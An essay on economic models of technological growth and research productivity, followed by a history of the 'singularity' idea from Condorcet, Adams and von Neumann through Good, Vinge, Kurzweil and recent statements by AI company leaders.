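The more serious problem is that people in these models always try the same share of combinations, however many there are. With 127 things and a success rate of 1%, they would have to produce about 10³⁶ inventions in a single step. Cortês and colleagues suggested slowing the equation down to reflect the limited number of inventors, but left this for later work. Without that change, the equation mainly shows what would happen if Weitzman's limit didn't exist.

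### When only the best combination counts

Charles Jones looked for a way to keep the huge number of combinations without getting explosive growth. In his model, each combination is a recipe with a random level of productivity, and people use only the best recipe they know. N ingredients give 2ᴺ recipes, since a recipe can include or leave out each ingredient.

After people have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one will beat the record is about 1/K, just as the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days is 1/K if the climate isn't changing. New records therefore become rarer as people try more recipes. How much each new record improves on the last depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common extremely good recipes are.

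If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the share with a productivity above x is e^(−x). Among K recipes, the record should be near the level that one in K exceeds, so e^(−x) = 1/K, and x is the natural logarithm of K. With N ingredients there are 2ᴺ recipes, which puts the record near 0.693N. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the record by only about 0.7.

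Other distributions give very different results. The table shows the median record for standard versions of four of them. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of productivity follows the normal bell curve. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy, has a much thinner tail than the other three.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Exponential | Normal | Lognormal | Gompertz |
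|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 25 | 2.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.2 | 4.8 | 126 | 2.7 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.1 | 7.1 | 1,210 | 3.4 |

The same supply of combinations can produce steady, accelerating or slowing growth, depending on how rare the best ones are. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the record eventually grows by 2% a year with the exponential distribution and by 1% with the normal one. With the lognormal distribution, the record's growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every moment. With the Gompertz distribution, the record rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth slows.

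Even the steady cases require the number of ingredients to grow exponentially, and Jones gets that growth from a growing population of researchers. If researchers added the same number of ingredients every year, the record in the exponential column would rise by the same amount each year.

The model also requires researchers to evaluate an enormous number of recipes, since going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds about a trillion. Jones replies that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at once, and that chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching every line of play. Some evidence suggests that inventors don't combine things at random. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, found that patents on two technologies start to use similar language years before anyone first combines them. But even if researchers can dismiss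 bad recipes quickly, they may still overlook the best one in a trillion.

Jones also treats the recipes as independent draws, although two recipes that share 39 of their 40 ingredients would probably be similar. He expects the result to hold if the similarity fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he doesn't work this out.

Patent records give the model some support. If very good ideas are fairly common, improvements tend to be large, and a constant number of patents per year could sustain exponential growth. That fits the US record for 1915, 1950 and 1985, when inventors received about 40,000 patents in each year. By 2019 they were receiving 186,000 a year, which fits the case where very good ideas are rare, improvements are small, and steady growth requires more and more of them.

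Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, and found that their yearly number rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century. The rise was uneven, with little change between 1950 and 1980, but it is hard to reconcile with a constant supply of large improvements.

### The idea production function

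Economists often leave out the individual combinations and describe research with a single equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = cLᵃAᵖ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The power a measures how much extra researchers add. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and if a is less than 1, output less than doubles because some of them duplicate each other's work. The power p measures how existing technology affects the search for new technology.

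If L is constant, this is the equation for the growth curves described earlier, with p in place of r. The percentage growth rate is cLᵃA^(p − 1), so as technology improves it falls if p is below 1, stays the same if p is 1 and rises without limit if p is above 1. The table shows what happens if technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year:

| p | Year when A reaches 4 | Growth rate at that point | Later |
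|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 375 | 0.125% | keeps slowing |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1% | keeps slowing |
| 1 | 69 | 2% | stays at 2% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 4% | infinite at year 100 |

When p is positive, each advance makes the next one easier, but percentage growth can still slow down. With p = 0.5, for example, researchers whose technology is four times as good make twice as much absolute progress per year, but technology's percentage growth rate is half what it was.

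Romer's 1990 model has p = 1 and a = 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. This fits the facts badly, because US growth has averaged about 2% a year for two centuries despite large increases in research spending (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*). In 1995, Charles Jones proposed setting p below 1 instead.

With p below 1, growth can stay constant if the number of researchers keeps increasing. For cLᵃA^(p − 1) to stay the same, Lᵃ has to grow as fast as A^(1 − p). If researchers increase by n per year, technology settles at a growth rate of

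g = an/(1 − p).

For example, if a = 1, p = 0 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology also grows by 2%. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero.

### The burden of knowledge

Earlier discoveries can raise p by giving researchers better instruments and more ideas to combine. But people may also make the easiest discoveries first, which would lower p.

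The economist Benjamin Jones has studied another possible drag, which he calls the burden of knowledge. Before people can add to a field, they must learn what is already known, and there is more to learn as the field advances. They can study for longer or specialise, but specialists need to work with others who know the rest. According to Fort and colleagues, Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams.

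Longer training can leave people less time to invent. If people used to start inventing at 25 and now start at 30, but still retire at 65, each has 35 years to invent instead of 40, a loss of one-eighth. Less obviously, larger teams can reduce the number of problems researchers work on. If a problem that one person could once solve now takes four, the same number of researchers can work on only a quarter as many problems, though each team may achieve more than one person did.

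People can avoid some of this burden by treating a finished invention as a single part. Fink and Teimouri give the example of GPS, which combines atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. Someone who builds a guided missile can use GPS without knowing how to make an atomic clock. Fink and Teimouri tested the benefit by repeatedly turning useful pairs into single components in their lists of words, recipes and drug therapies. After 20 rounds, someone with a limited number of randomly chosen components could make 2 to 28 times as many things as before.

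Combining components into modules too often can backfire. Fink and Teimouri compare it to a child who glues together Lego bricks that only occasionally belong together. The child ends up with many modules for toys that can't be finished and too few ordinary bricks. So a growing stock of inventions can make research either easier or harder, and we need data to tell which effect is larger.

### Has research become less productive?

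*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity in industries, products, individual firms and the whole economy. It defines this as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. That is a decline of 6 or 7% a year over about 45 years.

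Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity in farming, measured by crop yields, and in medicine, measured partly by life expectancy. In these fields, as in computing, progress continued at about the same rate while the number of researchers soared, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines can't account for. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year on this measure, and by 8–10% a year in private firms. If it falls by 5% a year, the number of researchers has to double about every 14 years to keep growth steady.

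These figures also give a rough idea of p. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year while the number of researchers grows by 5%. If a = 1, the formula for g gives 1 − p = 2.5, so p is −1.5. With that value of p and a constant number of researchers, doubling technology would cut its growth rate to less than a fifth of the previous rate. If researchers often duplicate each other's work and a is only 0.4, p is 0. But p stays below 1 however small a is, as long as extra researchers contribute something and nothing else in the equation has changed.

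Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected early on that there is no obvious reason to use percentage growth as the benchmark. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels per acre to the harvest every year. That is 2% growth when the harvest is 100 bushels, but only 1% when it is 200. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders have become half as productive, though they still add as many bushels as before. This is a good reason not to conclude that researchers have got worse at their jobs. It matters less for acceleration, since exponential growth requires the breeders to add more bushels every year.

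Fort and colleagues raise a different objection. Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from economic growth instead of counting them. If something else held back growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, ideas would seem to be getting harder to find even if they weren't. Fort and colleagues add that the equation can fit any industry or period perfectly with a suitable choice of p, so a good fit does little to test the equation.

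They therefore examined how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they linked to census records covering all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Research spending roughly tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as in Bloom and colleagues' data. But the number of patents per dollar of research rose, as did the numbers of breakthrough patents and citations from other firms, which suggests that firms weren't just patenting more trivial ideas.

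The results depended on which firms were studied. Patents per research dollar fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier researchers had often relied on. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also dropped from 73% to 12%, so studies of manufacturing alone miss most of the recent ones.

Fort and colleagues also looked at what happened when individual firms increased their research spending. A 10% increase was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. These are correlations, and firms may spend more on research when they already have promising ideas. But that tendency could explain the rise from 2.6% to 4.8% only if it had become stronger over time.

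The second step, from patents to sales per worker, didn't weaken either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But the growth that remained after accounting for patents and for firms' size and age declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues don't know why, though one possibility they mention is that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

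These results weaken the case that researchers are finding fewer ideas, but they don't show that p is 1 or more. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, depends on how fast the stock of ideas grows, and more patents per dollar doesn't necessarily mean faster growth. A stock of 100 patents that gains 10 in a year grows by 10%, while a stock of 1,000 that gains 50 grows by only 5%, despite having five times as many new patents. Fort and colleagues accept this point for individual firms, but find that the total stock of US patents has been growing faster, which counts against a steady decline.

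Charles Jones's model suggests how both sides could be right. If most new ideas are small improvements, researchers can find more patentable ideas per person while steady economic growth still requires ever more researchers. Fort and colleagues also grant that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find.

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) also dispute that research productivity is falling. They argue that if research had become 8–10% less productive every year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but firms have spent more. Using census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they estimate that the extra revenue from an additional dollar of accumulated research has roughly doubled since the 1970s.

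They think rivals now make innovations obsolete sooner, which is why the economy hasn't grown faster. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, soon had more than 18 competitors, and Lotus overtook it within a few years. If one firm's gain is partly another's loss, research can be very profitable for each firm without adding as much to the whole economy. Rising returns explain why firms keep investing, but they are weak evidence that technology as a whole has become easier to improve.

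Some people accept that ideas get harder to find but don't expect progress to slow down. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a forum post, argues that people also get better at finding them. It argues that this improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty over the long run, because growth has accelerated through most of history. In the equation, much of the improvement could come from a rising L, so past acceleration doesn't require p to be above 1.

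Recombination can therefore go with steady, slowing or explosive growth, and counting the possible combinations can't tell us which to expect. If the number of researchers is fixed, explosive growth requires p to be above 1, and the evidence so far makes that unlikely. But better technology can also support more people, and so more researchers. Suppose L rises in proportion to Aˢ. The equation then becomes

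dA/dt = constant × A^(as + p),

and growth is explosive if as + p is greater than 1. With a = 1 and p = −1.5, every doubling of technology would have to bring nearly six times as many researchers just to keep growth exponential, and more than that to make it explosive. With p = 0.5, anything above 1.4 times as many would be enough for an explosion.

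## Who noticed the acceleration, and who called it a singularity?

The idea that knowledge grows faster the more of it people have is older than the equations for it. In the 18th and 19th centuries, people described this feedback loop in words, usually in arguments about politics or food. Nobody seems to have called its end point a singularity until the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularized the word, had a different cause in mind, the creation of machines more intelligent than people.

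### Condorcet and Engels

Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, wrote *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* while hiding from arrest during the Reign of Terror. He died in prison in 1794, and the book came out the following year. In it, he hoped for equality between nations, equality within them and the improvement of human beings themselves. He thought students of history could make forecasts as scientists do, so long as they claimed no more certainty than their observations could support.

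In Condorcet's account, knowledge accelerates because scientific progress improves teaching, and better teaching leads to more science. He pointed out that people leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had. Better tools also helped. Logarithms shortened some calculations that had been too long for anyone to finish, and he credited them with widening every science that tests its theories against numbers.

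Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, argues that Condorcet was also the first to model runaway growth in intelligence mathematically. The model starts from Condorcet's 1785 theorem, now called the jury theorem. Suppose the members of a group vote independently on whether a statement is true, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100%. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

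Prasad connects this to the *Sketch*. A society that makes better judgements will teach people better, so each person will be right more often. It will also develop technology that improves health, so the population will grow. Both changes make the majority's next judgements more accurate. Prasad calls the approach to 100% accuracy "Condorcet's singularity".

This is a feedback loop, but not an explosive one, because each added person helps less. Going from one person to 11 raises the majority's chance of being right by 15 percentage points, while everyone after the 101st combined can add only about two. The result also depends on people judging independently, and if each is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. Condorcet died before he could write the longer work that was meant to contain his proofs, so the combined model seems to be largely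 Prasad's reconstruction.

Prasad's case is stronger on the predictions. Condorcet expected average lifespans to keep rising forever and thought education might improve people's mental faculties. Kurzweil made similar predictions two centuries later.

Condorcet also asked whether a growing population might eventually bring ruin. According to Prasad, he accepted that limited resources could stop population growth but thought increasing knowledge could keep progress going. Thomas Malthus wrote his 1798 essay on population partly in reply. He argued that population tends to grow geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8), while the food supply grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4).

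Engels (1844), in *Outlines of a Critique*, accepted that land was limited but asked where anyone had proved that its productivity grew as slowly as Malthus claimed. He argued that Malthus had left out science, which grows geometrically and at least as fast as population, because each generation adds to science in proportion to the knowledge it inherits, just as it adds to the population in proportion to the size of the generation before. Engels thought farming owed much of its recent progress to just two chemists, Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig.

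Engels's progression is the case p = 1 in the idea production function, where twice as much knowledge leads to twice as much new knowledge each year. He had no more proof of it than Malthus had of his own progression. He also didn't expect science to reach an end point, and exponential growth doesn't have one. He wanted to show that people were going hungry because of private property and competition, even though the earth could easily feed them.

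### Henry Adams works out a date

In *Philosophy and the Singularity*, Steinhart thinks the American historian Henry Adams was probably the first person to describe a technological singularity. Unlike Condorcet and Engels, Adams tried to measure the acceleration and calculate where it would end.

In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) measured progress by the power the world got from coal, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He found a similar rate for ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that for each decade back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

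A fixed doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration came from his assumption that power had doubled only every 25 or 50 years in the 18th century. He had no data for this, and wrote that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", but he needed to show that the doubling time had changed.

His main explanation was that nature's forces attract the human mind as the sun attracts a comet, pulling harder as the mind gets closer. He also noticed that the number of people working on new sources of power had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and that they had far better instruments. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, and thought that one more generation of such progress would require "a new social mind".

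In January 1909 Adams finished an essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which later appeared in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He now compared thought to water, which suddenly changes form when it freezes or boils. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the phase of thought that had just ended, from 1600 to 1900. He supposed that each phase moves at the square of the previous phase's speed, and that its length in years is the square root of the previous phase's length.

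The phase before 1600 would have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. He rounded the square root of 300 to about 17.5, so an Electric Phase would last that many years and end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4, so an Ethereal Phase would end four years later, in 1921, and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities".

Adams also considered what would happen if the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years and about four and a half years, and the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025. He called the difference negligible. The last phase does lengthen by only a few months, but its end date moves by more than a century.

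There is a worse problem, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Applying his rule to the same 300 years in different units gives very different dates:

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
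| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

The rule doesn't lead to an end. Repeatedly taking square roots in years gives phases of 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and so on. Their lengths approach one year but never fall below it, so the phases could continue forever. Adams got an end date only because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase. It would be a mistake to read his 2025 date as an early forecast of modern AI.

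Adams didn't insist on the dates. He wrote that thought might settle into a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning into vapour. He left it to physicists to find better values.

### Counting inventions and papers

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave a simpler explanation in 1922. People make inventions out of what they already have, so the more they have, the more they can invent. Nobody could have built a tram in the last ice age, however clever they were. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that Ogburn treated mental ability as nearly constant and saw the accumulation of earlier inventions as the more fundamental cause. He supported this with a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the telephone and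 natural selection.

Ogburn compared the growth of inventions to compound interest, but noted where the comparison fails. People sometimes lose knowledge, and some inventions lead to far more than others. The steam engine, for example, changed much more than the steam turbine. He therefore expected progress to come in jumps separated by quieter periods, and warned that a formula that fitted the past might not hold in the future. He also wondered whether people would one day have to study for 40 or 50 years before they were ready for adult life, an early version of the idea now called the burden of knowledge.

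In 1951 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, reported that the number of papers in one field of mathematics had grown exponentially from 1760 to 1880, though he thought the first ten papers were too few to judge by. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price reported in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century, so consistently that he called it a "fundamental law".

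*Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* gives Derek de Solla Price's estimate that science had grown 100,000-fold in three centuries. Doubling every 15 years would produce that growth in about 250 years, which roughly agrees with his estimate. These figures fit Engels's geometric growth quite well, but they are based on counts of journals and papers, and twice as many papers need not contain twice as much new knowledge.

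Price also saw that this growth had to stop. If one person in a thousand were a scientist, and the number of scientists doubled every 15 years while the population doubled every 50, everybody would be a scientist in a little over 200 years. Price expected growth to follow a logistic curve and level off.

### One sentence about von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to create game theory and the modern computer, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in an account of his life and work titled *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about how technology and people's way of life were changing faster and faster. Ulam wrote that this "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

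Ulam wrote only that one sentence on the subject. He didn't say which of them had used the word "singularity", and he mentioned no date, growth curve or thinking machine. Later writers have made the sentence sound more definite. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Prasad writes that people quoted von Neumann as claiming that progress was approaching a mathematical singularity. Either account may be right, but Ulam's sentence doesn't establish it.

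Theodore Modis, a physicist who has criticised forecasts of a singularity, takes the word "appearance" as a hint that the approach to a singularity was an illusion. Ulam knew that von Neumann's extrapolations could fail. On the next page he described von Neumann predicting political events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Von Neumann predicted most of the Second World War correctly this way, but wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards. Still, "gives the appearance" may simply mean "looks as if", and a single phrase from Ulam's summary is very weak evidence of what von Neumann thought.

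In an article for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) warned that technology was bringing on a crisis. Since the 18th century, people had gained cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications, and each made the other two more effective.

But human habits and reaction times had hardly changed. People mostly used the extra speed to do things over larger areas, rather than to do the same things in less time. Expanding this way had been fairly safe while there was room. By 1955, weapons could threaten any country on earth, and technology was still accelerating. Von Neumann expected the crisis to get much worse by 1980 and wrote that nobody could say how it would end.

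The article counts against the idea that he thought the acceleration was an illusion. It also suggests that when he said human affairs could not continue as we know them, he may have meant that technology was outgrowing the countries that used it and that the political order would have to change. He said the limit applied to the room that had kept progress safe, and that progress itself could go on, though he wasn't predicting that it would be infinite. He also didn't expect machines to take over from people, at least in his account of the crisis.

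### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines would drive the acceleration. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

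In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the 20th century.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect at least one round of improvement, but not necessarily an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, that machine designs one 25% better than itself, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the last, but none ever becomes even two and a half times as good as the first. For an explosion, each round has to make the next one easy enough or fast enough.

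Good's definition also has a gap, because a machine that is better at design than any one person may still be worse than thousands of people who share ideas and instruments. If invention depends on a collective brain, as Muthukrishna and Henrich argue, the machine would have to outperform the whole research community to surpass human invention. Many copies of the machine might do so, but Good's definition doesn't guarantee it.

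Good's argument did not include a growth curve. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had already published one in 1960, a formula for world population that goes to infinity in 2026, but they attributed the acceleration to people rather than machines. Vinge combined Good's explanation, that machines would design better machines, with Ulam's word "singularity".

The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes Vinge's account of how he came to use the term. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, then published a 900-word piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared the change to the centre of a black hole. He added that the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to slow progress before they could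 set an understandable story more than a century ahead.

Two years later, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described six milestones that he thought would lead to infinite intelligence in a finite time, according to Prasad. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers and are themselves programs running on those computers. After one doubling, they run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. Then they need six months, then three, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the researchers are people, each doubling still takes two years and growth is only exponential.

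This example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of thinking and nothing else. If chips become harder to improve, or a factory takes a year to build however fast its designers think, the example no longer leads to an infinity.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge said he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for three decades. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, and the wider window has four years left.

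He described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might do so together. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought extending human intelligence might be easier than building intelligence from scratch, and he saw the internet as a combined human and machine tool whose power people greatly underestimated.

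Vinge expected the runaway itself, though, to come from greater intelligence. Animals adapt through natural selection, a process of trial and error in the real world over many generations. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that a mind able to run such simulations even faster would bring a change as great as the one that separated humans from other animals. Without greater-than-human intelligence, he thought, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw this as his main difference from von Neumann, who he thought was describing ordinary progress.

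Vinge based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so his estimate depended on how powerful the brain is. At a 1992 workshop, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons did much more computing than people assumed, so hardware might be ten billion times too weak.

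Vinge wrote that if those sceptics were right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. Even with powerful enough hardware, he thought developing the software would probably take many failed attempts. The hardware trend was therefore only part of his forecast, and he had no similar trend for discovering how to make a machine think.

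### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Moravec and Kurzweil relied even more on trends in computing. According to Prasad, Moravec predicted in 1988 that Moore's law and similar trends would lead to robots that reason and behave better than humans within roughly 50 years. Steinhart describes an earlier example of this method, a 1961 magazine article in which the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine used trend curves to argue that something big would happen in the early 21st century.

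Kurzweil turned the trend into a general law in his 2001 essay on accelerating returns. He argued that biological and technological evolution both use the methods produced at one stage to create the next. Engineers use current computers to design the next generation, for instance, so the pace increases. As a technology becomes more effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds up progress further.

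Kurzweil accepted that any particular technology eventually reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes could shrink only so far, but by then engineers had transistors, and later they put many transistors on one chip. Each technology follows an S-curve, and he argued that the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth.

The essay includes a simple mathematical version of this argument. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

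V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, which gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

This is exponential growth. He then let N, the amount people spend on computing, grow exponentially as well:

dW/dt = c₁c₂NW.

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂N, so it doubles whenever spending does. If spending doubles every ten years and W initially grows at 5% a year, W will be growing at 10% a year after ten years and 20% a year after twenty. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil saw in his data, and it never reaches infinity.

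In these equations, computers entirely replace researchers, doing the work that Condorcet gave to educated citizens and Adams to "many thousands" of trained minds. The equations also assume that progress gets no harder, which is p = 1 again. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law takes ever more researchers, which makes that assumption doubtful, especially since later chip designers also had far more computing power to help them.

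In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and set the singularity in 2045. He calculated that by then, the machine intelligence people created each year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book.

The year 2045 is therefore when an extended trend passes a level that Kurzweil chose, not when a formula becomes infinite. At one doubling a year, a level a thousand times lower would be reached about ten years earlier, and the trend gives no basis for choosing between levels. People can at least check the 2029 prediction, though they may disagree about which tests a machine has to pass.

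In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. He described the singularity as people merging with AI and gaining millions of times the computing power of their own brains. He has been unusually consistent, but that isn't evidence that he is right. AI progress since 2005 supports the 2029 forecast more than the 2045 one, because the later date also depends on connecting brains to computers on a huge scale.

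### AI leaders take up the word

Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about the singularity as something still to come. By 2025, some heads of AI companies were writing as though it had begun. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", although daily life had changed much less than people might have expected.

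Altman's reasons combine several older ideas. Like Kurzweil, he expected both better tools and more spending to speed up progress. Scientists were already telling him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and researchers could use it to develop better AI. He called this a "larval version" of machines improving themselves, since people still did much of the work. He also expected profits from AI to pay for more computing power, and robots eventually to build more robots and data centres.

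But Altman expected people to get used to each new ability and soon demand the next, while still loving their families and swimming in lakes, whereas Vinge had in mind a sudden, incomprehensible change. The essay's evidence also supports less than its title suggests. Tripling a scientist's productivity gives research a one-time speedup. Progress would run away only if the resulting AI produced further gains large enough to outweigh any increase in difficulty.

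Elon Musk went further in January 2026, writing on his social network X that we had entered the singularity, but he gave no measurement that would let anyone check the claim.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been more wary of the word. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used "the Singularity" for the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, and rejected that idea. He argued that running experiments and building hardware take time, no matter how intelligent the designer is.

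Yet in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described a feedback loop much like Good's. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so helping to build its successors. He thought that within one or two years, one generation of AI might be able to build the next without human help.

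## What does the word "singularity" claim?

Altman and Amodei disagreed about the word "singularity", but they meant different things by it and may expect much the same future. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, some of which conflict. For example, one is that progress becomes infinitely fast, while another is the midpoint of an S-curve, when progress starts to slow down.

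Most people who use the word are making at least one of four claims:

- **Infinity:** some quantity, such as knowledge or output, becomes infinite at a definite date.
- **Horizon:** beyond some point, people today can't predict what will happen.
- **Runaway intelligence:** intelligent systems design better ones, which design better ones still, until they far surpass people. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word this way.
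- **Fast change:** the world changes far faster than it does now, but at a finite speed.

Sandberg thought that few people, if any, believed the first claim. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) didn't include it among what he called the three major schools of singularity thought, which are accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He complained that people kept mashing these three together into "Singularity paste".

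Yudkowsky gave each school a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claims support each other: advances in technology speed up further advances, technology may soon produce minds smarter than ours, and those minds could improve themselves and make the future very strange. The strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 can't also hold that nobody can predict anything after superhuman AI arrives, or that such AI will make progress much faster than the old trend.

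### How the claims come apart

Runaway intelligence and a mathematical infinity are separate ideas, and either can occur without the other. Suppose each AI system takes a month to design a successor that is 10% better. After ten years, the latest system is about 93,000 times as good as the first, but it never becomes infinitely good because every round still takes a month. Von Foerster's population formula, by contrast, reaches infinity without any increase in intelligence.

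Runaway intelligence also need not bring fast change in the rest of the world. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks. In one of their examples, an AI's intelligence grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite, but output need not follow. If a firm needs ten days of thinking and ten days of building to make a machine, infinitely fast thinking still leaves ten days of building, so output only doubles. For output to explode too, the AI must be able to keep finding better ways to do the physical work.

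Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* applies a similar distinction to AI development. AI might speed up the writing of better software long before it speeds up chip production, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

The world could also change very fast without runaway intelligence. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. The economy then doubles in months instead of years, partly because factories can make machine workers on demand, while people have to grow up first. The model doesn't assume that a faster-growing economy speeds up technological progress.

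A horizon doesn't require acceleration. Suppose human ability stays at 100 on some scale while machines start at 20 and gain two points a year. The machines match us in year 40 and then pass us, though their progress never sped up. If we can't predict what smarter minds will do, our forecasts fail from then on, just as they would after an explosion. Sandberg also describes a model of supply and demand in which prices can become chaotic, so that a tiny error in today's figures soon makes a forecast worthless. This can happen even in an economy that isn't growing. Moore's law, on the other hand, shows that people can predict some rapid change quite well.

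### What an infinity means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. The hyperbolic growth formula 1/(1 − 0.02t) has the same kind of singularity, called a pole, at year 50.

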